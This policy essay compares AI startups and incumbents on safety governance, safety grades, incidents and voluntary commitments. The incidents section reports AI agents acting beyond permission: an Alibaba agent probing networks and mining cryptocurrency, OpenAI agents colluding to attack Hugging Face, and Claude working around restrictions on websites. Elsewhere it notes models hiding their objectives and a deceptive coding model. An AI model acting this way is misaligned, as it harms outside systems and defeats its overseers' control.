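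In October 2025, OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained further safeguards before agreeing not to oppose the change. On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release.

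On paper, this power is more direct than that of Anthropic's trustees. Anthropic's directors may weigh profit against safety, while OpenAI's are supposed to disregard profit. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the same people switch between the two roles. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation also has a stake in its company, worth about $130 billion at the time of the reorganisation, and a long delay could reduce what it has to give away.

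It isn't clear whether OpenAI's committee has ever stopped a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI's management did publicly delay a release in July 2025, when Altman postponed the company's open-weight model for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model the next month.

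### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

After Google bought DeepMind, the lab's founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give it some independence, because they thought a single company shouldn't control very powerful AI, according to The Wall Street Journal. Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later, after ChatGPT had alarmed its executives, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory and assigned the combined group to build its leading models.

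Google DeepMind now has internal councils that review the risks of its models, but Alphabet's management has the final say. Page and Brin could replace the board if they disagreed. Managers used their power both to hold back LaMDA and to launch Bard. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after public ridicule of its inaccurate pictures of historical figures, rather than after an internal review.

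Zuckerberg controls about three-fifths of Meta's votes with roughly an eighth of its shares, and is both chairman and chief executive. No shareholder or director could block a release he was determined to make. A lawsuit by the Massachusetts attorney general alleges that he used this authority in 2020 to reject a permanent ban on Instagram filters that imitate plastic surgery, which staff had proposed out of concern for young users' mental health. Meta has postponed AI models, including its largest Llama 4 model in 2025, but reportedly because their performance was disappointing.

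Musk has similar control of xAI. The company began as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped that status by May 2024, while it was still a startup. In July 2025 it launched its Grok 4 model a day after the Grok chatbot praised Hitler in public posts. In January 2026 it restricted Grok's ability to edit photographs of real people after regulators in several countries objected to sexualised images. There is no public sign that anyone at SpaceX other than Musk could make xAI delay a model.

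Formal limits on the people in charge show the opposite pattern from the one the incumbency claim would suggest. DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have a parent business that could pay for a delay, yet they have the fewest such limits. At Anthropic and OpenAI, at least one body outside management has a legal duty to put something ahead of profit, though these arrangements have seldom been seriously tested, and OpenAI's failed in 2023.

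### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's securities filings show the pressures on a frontier developer in unusual detail. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that an amendment of 2 November 2026 put the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure over the next two decades. That is about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. The minimum commitment to Google's cloud alone had risen by nearly $7 billion in a week.

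Spread evenly over 20 years, the commitments would cost about $45 billion a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, and CBS News reports that the listing raised $81.3 billion. Even with no sales, this money could cover more than four years of payments, before salaries and other costs. The real payments probably won't be even, but Anthropic could afford to delay a model by a few months. A slowdown lasting several years would be much harder, because the company has ordered computing power expecting sales to keep growing.

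That growth is expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

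In the November amendment, Anthropic also warned investors that it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting the threshold could bring additional safety requirements. Anthropic gave this warning while asking investors to pay for faster growth.

The original October filing devoted about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out several that bear on safety:

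- AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".
- Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could undermine that work or the training of later models.
- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
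- The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

Proposals to make developers insure against catastrophes have a problem if insurers can't cover the full harm. A government would then have to cap the required insurance or cover the rest itself.

Anthropic also presented its safety work as a commercial risk. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's warning that its position on safety could bring heavier scrutiny and "disproportionate regulatory action". This complicates the idea that companies build a reputation for safety because it pays, since a reputation that may attract customers and staff can also create opponents in government.

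Investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk, so companies have a legal reason to list every one. This makes the warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing weak evidence of how it would behave. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company wrote much less about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone.

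### Whether a listing makes a startup an incumbent

A listed company has some features that people associate with incumbents. It must publish audited accounts and disclose important risks, and its shareholders can sue if it misleads them about safety. It can raise money without depending on a few venture funds. After an accident, its market value could fall by hundreds of billions of dollars in a day.

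However, the listing didn't give Anthropic an older business to protect, and its $1.3 trillion valuation was about 19 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that price are counting on future growth, which a delay in improving its models would threaten. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations.

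Public shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's founders, but Meta's experience shows that founders don't entirely ignore the share price. In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day as investors objected to its spending on virtual reality and AI. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg announced 11,000 job cuts. Yet he kept paying for the virtual-reality division, which lost more than $70 billion between late 2020 and 2025. If a controlling founder can spend that much on a project investors dislike, the founders of a profitable company could also fund a long safety delay, if they wanted one.

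Some investors may already have allowed for the cost of safety in the price they paid for Anthropic's shares. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might value the shares at a discount because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In most respects that matter for safety, then, the listing has made Anthropic more like a rich startup than like Alphabet.

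### Whether only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier

Some writers on AI policy think these ownership arrangements hardly matter. They argue that a safety-minded company has to stay at the frontier to do useful research and influence others, and that only profit-seeking investors and technology companies can supply the enormous computing power this takes. Those backers won't fund a model that the company might withhold for the public's sake, and will fund a less scrupulous rival instead. On this view, the companies left at the frontier will behave like profit-maximisers, whatever their founders intended, and a trust or non-profit will survive only until it interferes with profit.

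OpenAI's failed dismissal of Altman is the best evidence for the argument. Spending plans also support it, because companies will need to earn a return on the money. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that they will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic, similarly claims that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

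But Anthropic's dispute with the American military is evidence against the claim that investors won't tolerate principles that hurt a company's business. According to Nolan, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Two months later, investors still bought a record $81.3 billion of its shares.

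Anthropic lost some customers over the refusal, but holding back its best model would affect nearly all of them. Investors may also have been forgiving because the company's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. A company growing that fast can choose among investors and set its own terms. One that was falling behind would have less freedom just when it would probably be most tempted to cut precautions.

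Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and that the company has put about 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. People who intend to give their wealth away have less personal reason to take risks for money. But a founder who expects to do good with the shares may still want them to be worth as much as possible, and a pledge to donate wealth doesn't commit a founder to delaying a model at the expense of profit.

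### Staff who object and staff who leave

Employees can put pressure on a company because few people know how to build or test a frontier model. In 2023, OpenAI's staff proved they could reverse a board's decision, though they used that power to bring back the chief executive. In the autumn of 2026, two people used their departures to criticise the companies' approach to safety.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk. Both considered the danger serious, but they disagreed about whether someone who believes this should keep working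 at a company that builds the technology.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism matters particularly because outsiders rely on the safety reports to judge whether OpenAI tests its models properly, though it doesn't show that any particular report was wrong.

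Both resignations came from startups, but this is weak evidence about whether incumbents are safer. People who worry about catastrophic risks have been especially keen to work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so these companies have more employees who might resign over those risks.

On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If enough left, the companies would lose scarce skills and some of their credibility. But those who stayed would probably be less worried about the risks, and managers would hear fewer objections before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, has kept some influence from outside. He told Mills that he has since been invited to speak to current employees about his safety research, and that people inside the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

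## Safety grades and incident records compared

Pressure from owners, rivals and staff matters only if it changes how a company behaves. Outsiders can compare companies' behaviour by grading their safety practices or by recording the harm their models cause. Incumbents do not clearly do better than startups on either measure.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of safety practice. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company checks its models for dangerous capabilities and whether its staff can safely report problems. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, on the American scale where an A is worth 4, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0. The institute averaged the grades in each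 domain, then averaged the six domains.

The experts set each indicator's weight within its domain. The domains count equally, so the ten indicators on information sharing have the same total weight as the four on safety frameworks.

The table gives the scores from this edition and the two before it. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025, then added Alibaba in December and Mistral in 2026. xAI counts as a startup because it began as one.

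| Company | Type | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Startup | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Startup | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Incumbent | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Incumbent | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Startup | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Incumbent | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Startup | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Startup | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
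| Mistral | Startup | – | – | 0.33 |
| *Incumbents' average* | | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| *Startups' average* | | 1.39 | 1.66 | 1.21 |

No company earned a grade above C+ in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in every domain, but none scored above D+ for existential safety. The other six companies failed that domain.

Anthropic came first in five domains. It was the only company to publish both a description of how its models should behave and its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers.

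Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine companies that have published a whistleblowing policy, although older, larger companies have decades of experience with staff complaints that ought to help. Google DeepMind and Meta have shared some details or related policies. The experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba hadn't always treated staff who raised concerns in the way their policies would suggest.

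### Incumbents and startups side by side

In the 2026 edition, the three incumbents average 1.40 and the six startups 1.21. The gap of 0.19 is smaller than the step from a C to a C+, while the startups' scores range from 0.33 to 2.66. Of the 84 possible groups of three among the nine companies, 30 average at least 1.40, so three companies drawn at random would match or beat the incumbents' average more than a third of the time.

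The result also depends on which companies are included and how they are classified. Treating xAI as an incumbent, since it now belongs to SpaceX, would put the startups ahead by 1.32 to 1.21. Leaving out Mistral would make the averages almost equal, at 1.40 for incumbents and 1.39 for startups. When the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in December 2025, the startups led by 1.66 to 1.39.

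Individual scores can also change a lot in a few months. DeepSeek's rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in the second half of 2025, then fell to 0.47. DeepSeek publishes little about safety, so a little new evidence, or a different reading of the old evidence, could change its grade considerably. The difference of 0.19 between two small groups is much smaller than either of those changes.

The three highest-scoring companies average 2.32, and the other six average 0.75. Sorting companies by score always produces a gap, but these three also lead the market, and two of them are startups while one is an incumbent. Good grades are therefore more clearly associated with leading the market than with being an incumbent.

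Money could be part of the reason. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral have much smaller budgets than the leaders, and all three scored below 1, which suggests that a company needs money for a good grade, though the sample is small. Money doesn't guarantee one, since Meta and Alibaba are rich and scored 1.32 and 0.87. The leaders may also do well because they developed many of the practices the experts look for, such as safety frameworks, or because their more capable models attract more scrutiny.

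Grades differ more by country than by type of company. The five American companies average 1.78 and the four others 0.64. Among the American companies, the startups average 1.86 and the incumbents 1.67. In China, Alibaba's 0.87 is almost the same as Z.ai's 0.88, and DeepSeek scores well below both. Incumbents therefore have no consistent advantage over startups from the same country.

Part of the difference between countries may arise because Chinese developers give regulators material that an American company would publish. Chinese law requires them to register algorithms and complete security assessments before release. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a guide to the Chinese rules to help them allow for this difference in disclosure. However, China has no binding national rule specifically on frontier model risks, so the filings may not contain the missing tests for dangerous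 capabilities either.

In the current harms domain, which includes safety benchmarks and documented incidents, the incumbent Alibaba and the startup Z.ai each got a C-. Meta, another incumbent, got a D-, and xAI and Mistral failed. Alibaba did better on benchmarks than the experts expected, while Meta lost marks over harm to children.

### What a grade rewards

The institute relies mainly on public information. It admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. For example, it couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely publish that information. A careful but secretive company could therefore get a worse grade than a careless one with good documents.

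Answering the institute's questionnaire is one of the 37 indicators. The five companies that answered it, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai, ranked highest and averaged 1.83, while the four that didn't answer averaged 0.58. Companies with more safety work to describe have more reason to reply, so the answers alone probably don't explain the gap.

xAI had answered the questionnaire for earlier editions but didn't do so in 2026, when its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Its silence may account for some of the fall. But the experts also criticised the sexualised images that Grok had generated and found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

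Grades that reward disclosure might put incumbents at a disadvantage. A startup can use its safety reports to win customers and recruits who have never heard of it. An older company with a large legal department may worry more that a plaintiff will quote a candid report in court. If so, incumbents could be somewhat safer than their grades suggest. This would apply more to Alibaba than to Google, which already publishes a good deal about its testing.

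The institute also campaigns on AI risk. According to Fortune (2025), its president, Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation for letting competition override safety. When the 2026 grades came out, he said companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reports. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The outside experts gave the grades, but the institute chose the experts and gathered their evidence. Some of the experts also hold strong views. David Krueger, for example, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published by the institute.

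These views may well have lowered the grades, but probably for incumbents and startups alike. A reader who distrusts the panel's standards can still use the ranking, though with less confidence in the smaller differences.

eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use. When FAR.AI tried the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards held while Google's and xAI's did not, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

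### Two other ratings

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies averaged 41 points, and IBM scored highest with 95.

Wan and colleagues also break the results into 15 areas, such as training data, computing power and risks. Averaged across those areas, the five incumbents (Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta) score 48% and the eight startups score 39%. The incumbents' lead depends on IBM, without which their average falls to 37%.

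IBM's openness probably has more to do with its customers than its age. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose much more than the rest. The two companies ranked just below IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are startups that also sell to businesses. IBM may also have less to hide from competitors. It estimated the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, much less than that of a frontier model.

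Many of the 100 indicators have little to do with dangerous models. A company can earn points for reporting how much water its data centres used, for example. The results for risks and for mitigations, the steps a developer takes to reduce those risks, are more relevant:

| Company | Type | Disclosure on risks | Disclosure on mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Startup | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | Startup | 60% | 80% |
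| Google | Incumbent | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | Incumbent | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | Startup | 20% | 20% |
| Mistral | Startup | 0% | 20% |
| Alibaba | Incumbent | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Startup | 0% | 0% |

The two leading startups did better than Google in both areas, but the other three startups in the table did no better than Google in either. Anthropic did so without submitting its own report, so Wan and colleagues had to collect its public statements. Effort also affected the results, since companies that responded to their draft scores gained nearly ten points on average.

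Meta, an incumbent, and Mistral, a startup, both became less open. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The scoring criteria also became stricter between the two years, which explains part of each fall.

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, assessed what AI companies promise rather than what they disclose. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Microsoft 18%. Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the frameworks would have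 scored 51%.

The six incumbents' frameworks score 17% on average, and those of five of the startups score 20%. These figures leave out G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, because it is hard to classify and SaferAI helped write its framework. The startups range from 8% to 34%, while the incumbents all fall between 10% and 21%, so incumbents seem to have middling frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had promised certain steps, not how well the steps would work or whether the company took them. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind because, in its framework, it described possible threats more fully and committed more firmly to monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind used more phrases that left decisions to its own judgement. The ratings also predate February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. They aren't fully independent of the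 AI Safety Index either, because the index uses SaferAI's criteria in its safety frameworks domain.

In all three ratings, the average gap between incumbents and startups depends on one company:

| Rating | Incumbents | Startups | Effect of leaving out one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, 2026 | 1.40 | 1.21 | Without Mistral, the gap almost disappears |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | 48% | 39% | Without IBM, startups lead slightly |
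| SaferAI's framework ratings, 2025 | 17% | 20% | Without Anthropic, the gap disappears |

### Late and missing safety reports

A safety report costs little compared with the model it describes, so a lack of money doesn't explain why a large company would fail to publish one. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, although it had promised to publish one for major models, according to Fortune (2025). Stanford HAI notes that the report came out after a long delay, which British lawmakers criticized. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, its main model that year.

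xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. The company said it had tested the model internally but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. Two incumbents and a startup had therefore failed to publish basic safety information on time within a few months. Their oldest businesses and best-known brands hadn't made Google and Meta more reliable than xAI in this respect.

Some disputes in 2026 concern whether a report covered the model people were using. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an example from Google. In February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its model more time to reason. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

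Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a substantial improvement. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further checks. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all week, while Google cited tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

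OpenAI published a report with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated highly capable at hacking. OpenAI's safety framework appeared to require extra safeguards for a model with that rating, in case it acted against its operators' wishes. In the report's introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but it acknowledged on a later page that they might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI said that the framework was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the question before release.

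xAI's framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing that limit, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher's criticism of Anthropic is different: the company changed its rules when they became inconvenient.

These disputes are easiest to find at companies that publish detailed rules. Gallagher, of the watchdog The Midas Project, could compare OpenAI's report with its framework because both were public. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no framework, so they had no such rules to break.

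### Incidents and lawsuits

Both startups and incumbents have had incidents involving chatbots. Families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to their children's deaths. One family claims OpenAI removed safeguards in the weeks and months before the death. In another case, OpenAI said it had since replaced the version involved and that ChatGPT was no substitute for medical care. Google faces a similar lawsuit over Gemini. Google says Gemini told the user it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

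Lawsuits over Character.AI are harder to assign to one kind of company. The startup's founders were two researchers who left Google after it held back their chatbot. A mother who sued over her son's death also named Google, arguing that it helped create the product by supplying money, staff and technology. Google, which later rehired the founders, replied that Character.AI was a separate company that designed and ran its own models. The parties settled this case and four others in 2026. A count of incidents by company could list these cases under the startup, the incumbent or both.

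According to allegations in court filings unsealed in January 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved letting minors use companion chatbots for romantic and sexual conversations, despite repeated warnings from staff. Meta says that New Mexico's attorney general, who brought the case, quoted documents selectively. A jury later ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. The penalty is weak evidence about Meta's AI because the case was about the company's platforms as a whole, and Meta had asked the court to exclude any mention of AI chatbots.

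The sexualised images from xAI's Grok were a failure on a much larger scale. The Future of Life Institute cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million such images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed users, then announced restrictions 11 days later. Journalists found that people could still make similar images in the separate Grok app.

In other cases, people used a model to harm someone else. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 targets. The group broke into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the organisations affected and published a report, though critics wanted more technical detail. The experts also criticised Anthropic's military work, citing a reported link between Claude and a deadly strike on a school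 in Iran. Public evidence doesn't establish what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

Before a mass shooting in Canada in 2026, twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly seen signs of danger in a user's conversations and recommended telling the police. The company allegedly rejected the advice and banned the account, but the user opened another. OpenAI's chief executive later apologised, and the company made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. If these reports are right, OpenAI's monitoring found the danger, and the main failure was the decision not to tell the police.

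The incidents closest to what people fear from frontier models involve agents that act without permission. During training, Alibaba's experimental ROME agent probed the company's internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity before the company's researchers did, and they later described it in a paper.

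After the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The two companies with the best grades had both let their agents act on other people's systems without permission.

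The type of product explains this record better than the age of the company. Lawsuits over harm to users mostly involve companies with popular consumer chatbots, such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Unauthorised actions involve companies that build and test capable agents, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba. Both groups include startups and incumbents.

### Why incident counts mislead

A simple count would rank OpenAI among the worst companies and Z.ai among the best. But the number of incidents in the public record depends on four quantities:

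recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × share noticed × share made public

Only harm per use measures how safe the product is. In the earlier invented example, the careful company caused 100 harmful incidents and the careless one caused 10. Suppose half of the careful company's incidents become public, but only a tenth of the careless company's do. The record would then contain 50 incidents for the careful company and one for the careless one, although the careful company's model is ten times safer per use.

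Outsiders can't correct for this because companies publish little about how people use their models. Wan and colleagues found that companies earned only a quarter of the available points for usage data. Knowing the number of users wouldn't be enough, because a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night faces different risks from an accountant who asks it to check a spreadsheet. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so its shorter list of lawsuits from families doesn't show that Claude would be safer than ChatGPT for the same users.

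The way a company releases its models affects how many incidents people notice. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor conversations on their own servers. DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their frontier models, so people can run them on private computers, where the developer can't monitor their use. If a criminal uses one of those models to write malware, the victim may never learn which model the criminal used.

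Companies also decide which of their own failures to publish. Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign and Claude's actions on real websites, and Alibaba's researchers disclosed what their agent had done. Security researchers, not DeepSeek, discovered that the company had left a database of more than a million records, including users' conversations, open to the public. Self-reporting adds incidents to a company's record, but it can benefit the company, since a report that state-backed hackers chose Claude advertises Claude's abilities.

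Lawsuits also bias incident counts against rich companies. Lawyers have little reason to sue a firm that can't pay damages, and may add a wealthy partner to the case if the firm has one. American courts also hear more complaints about American products. Many of the claims against OpenAI and Google are still allegations, but a count would treat them the same as harms that a court or independent investigator had confirmed.

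Some comparisons remain useful. Google and OpenAI also offer image generators to huge numbers of people, but the institute lists no episode like Grok's for either company. The most likely explanation is that xAI had weaker safeguards. Response times are also worth comparing, because they don't depend on the number of users. DeepSeek secured its database within about half an hour of the researchers' warning, though it never replied to them.

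Comparing incident records and safety grades also requires considering what each company's models can do. A weak agent can't break into a well-protected computer network, however little its developer tests it. OpenAI's agents can, so OpenAI needs much stronger precautions than Mistral to be equally safe. The experts held all nine companies to the same standards, so OpenAI with a C could still pose more danger to the public than Mistral with an F.

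## Who signs voluntary commitments and who keeps them

Safety grades and incident records depend on what outsiders choose to measure. Voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law enforces, are another way to compare incumbents with startups. Each company decides whether to sign, and outsiders can then look for evidence that it kept its promises. If incumbents are more careful than startups, they should sign or keep more of these promises. Between 2023 and 2026, governments obtained four main sets of promises from frontier developers.

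### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies. Four were incumbents (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three were startups (OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection). Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen signatories were incumbents.

The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect their model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

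The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A signatory whose models never surpassed GPT-4 could argue that the commitments did not apply to it. The September text covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept their promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted an indicator as met only if what the company had published about itself by the end of 2024 showed that it was. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. Vague wording in the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

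| Company | Type | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Startup | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | Startup | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | Incumbent | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | Incumbent | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | Incumbent | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | Incumbent | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | Incumbent | September 2023 | 53% |
| Adobe | Incumbent | September 2023 | 50% |
| Nvidia | Incumbent | September 2023 | 50% |
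| Salesforce | Incumbent | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | Startup | September 2023 | 43% |
| Inflection | Startup | July 2023 | 37% |
| Palantir | Incumbent | September 2023 | 37% |
| Scale AI | Startup | September 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | Startup | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | Incumbent | July 2024 | 13% |

Wang and colleagues print 37% for Adobe, but their group averages work out only if Adobe scored 50%, so the table gives that figure.

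The ten incumbents averaged 54% and the six startups 53%. Among the startups, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 80% or more, and the other four scored below 45%. Scores differed much more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

Early signatories also did better, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%. Apple had only five months to publish evidence, but both of these groups had more than 15, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises matched the first group's existing business more closely.

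The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitments.

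As with the safety grades, a low score may reflect secrecy rather than bad conduct, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. Some scores are also too high. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no image or audio models got the points automatically.

The study also can't show how much the promises changed the companies' behavior. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have advertised that anyway.

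### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds.

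By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, according to METR. Some of the other eight may have done so since.

| Type | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | IBM, Samsung |
| Startups | Anthropic, Cohere, Magic, OpenAI, xAI | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Z.ai |
| Hard to classify | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |

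Six of the eight incumbents had kept this part of the promise, compared with five of the ten startups. This is the best result for incumbents in any of the four sets, but moving two companies from one column to the other would erase most of the gap. Some of the companies that had not kept it also had little to write about. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the Seoul summit, and Inflection was no longer trying to build frontier models. Mistral and Z.ai had not kept it either, although they were still trying to build such models.

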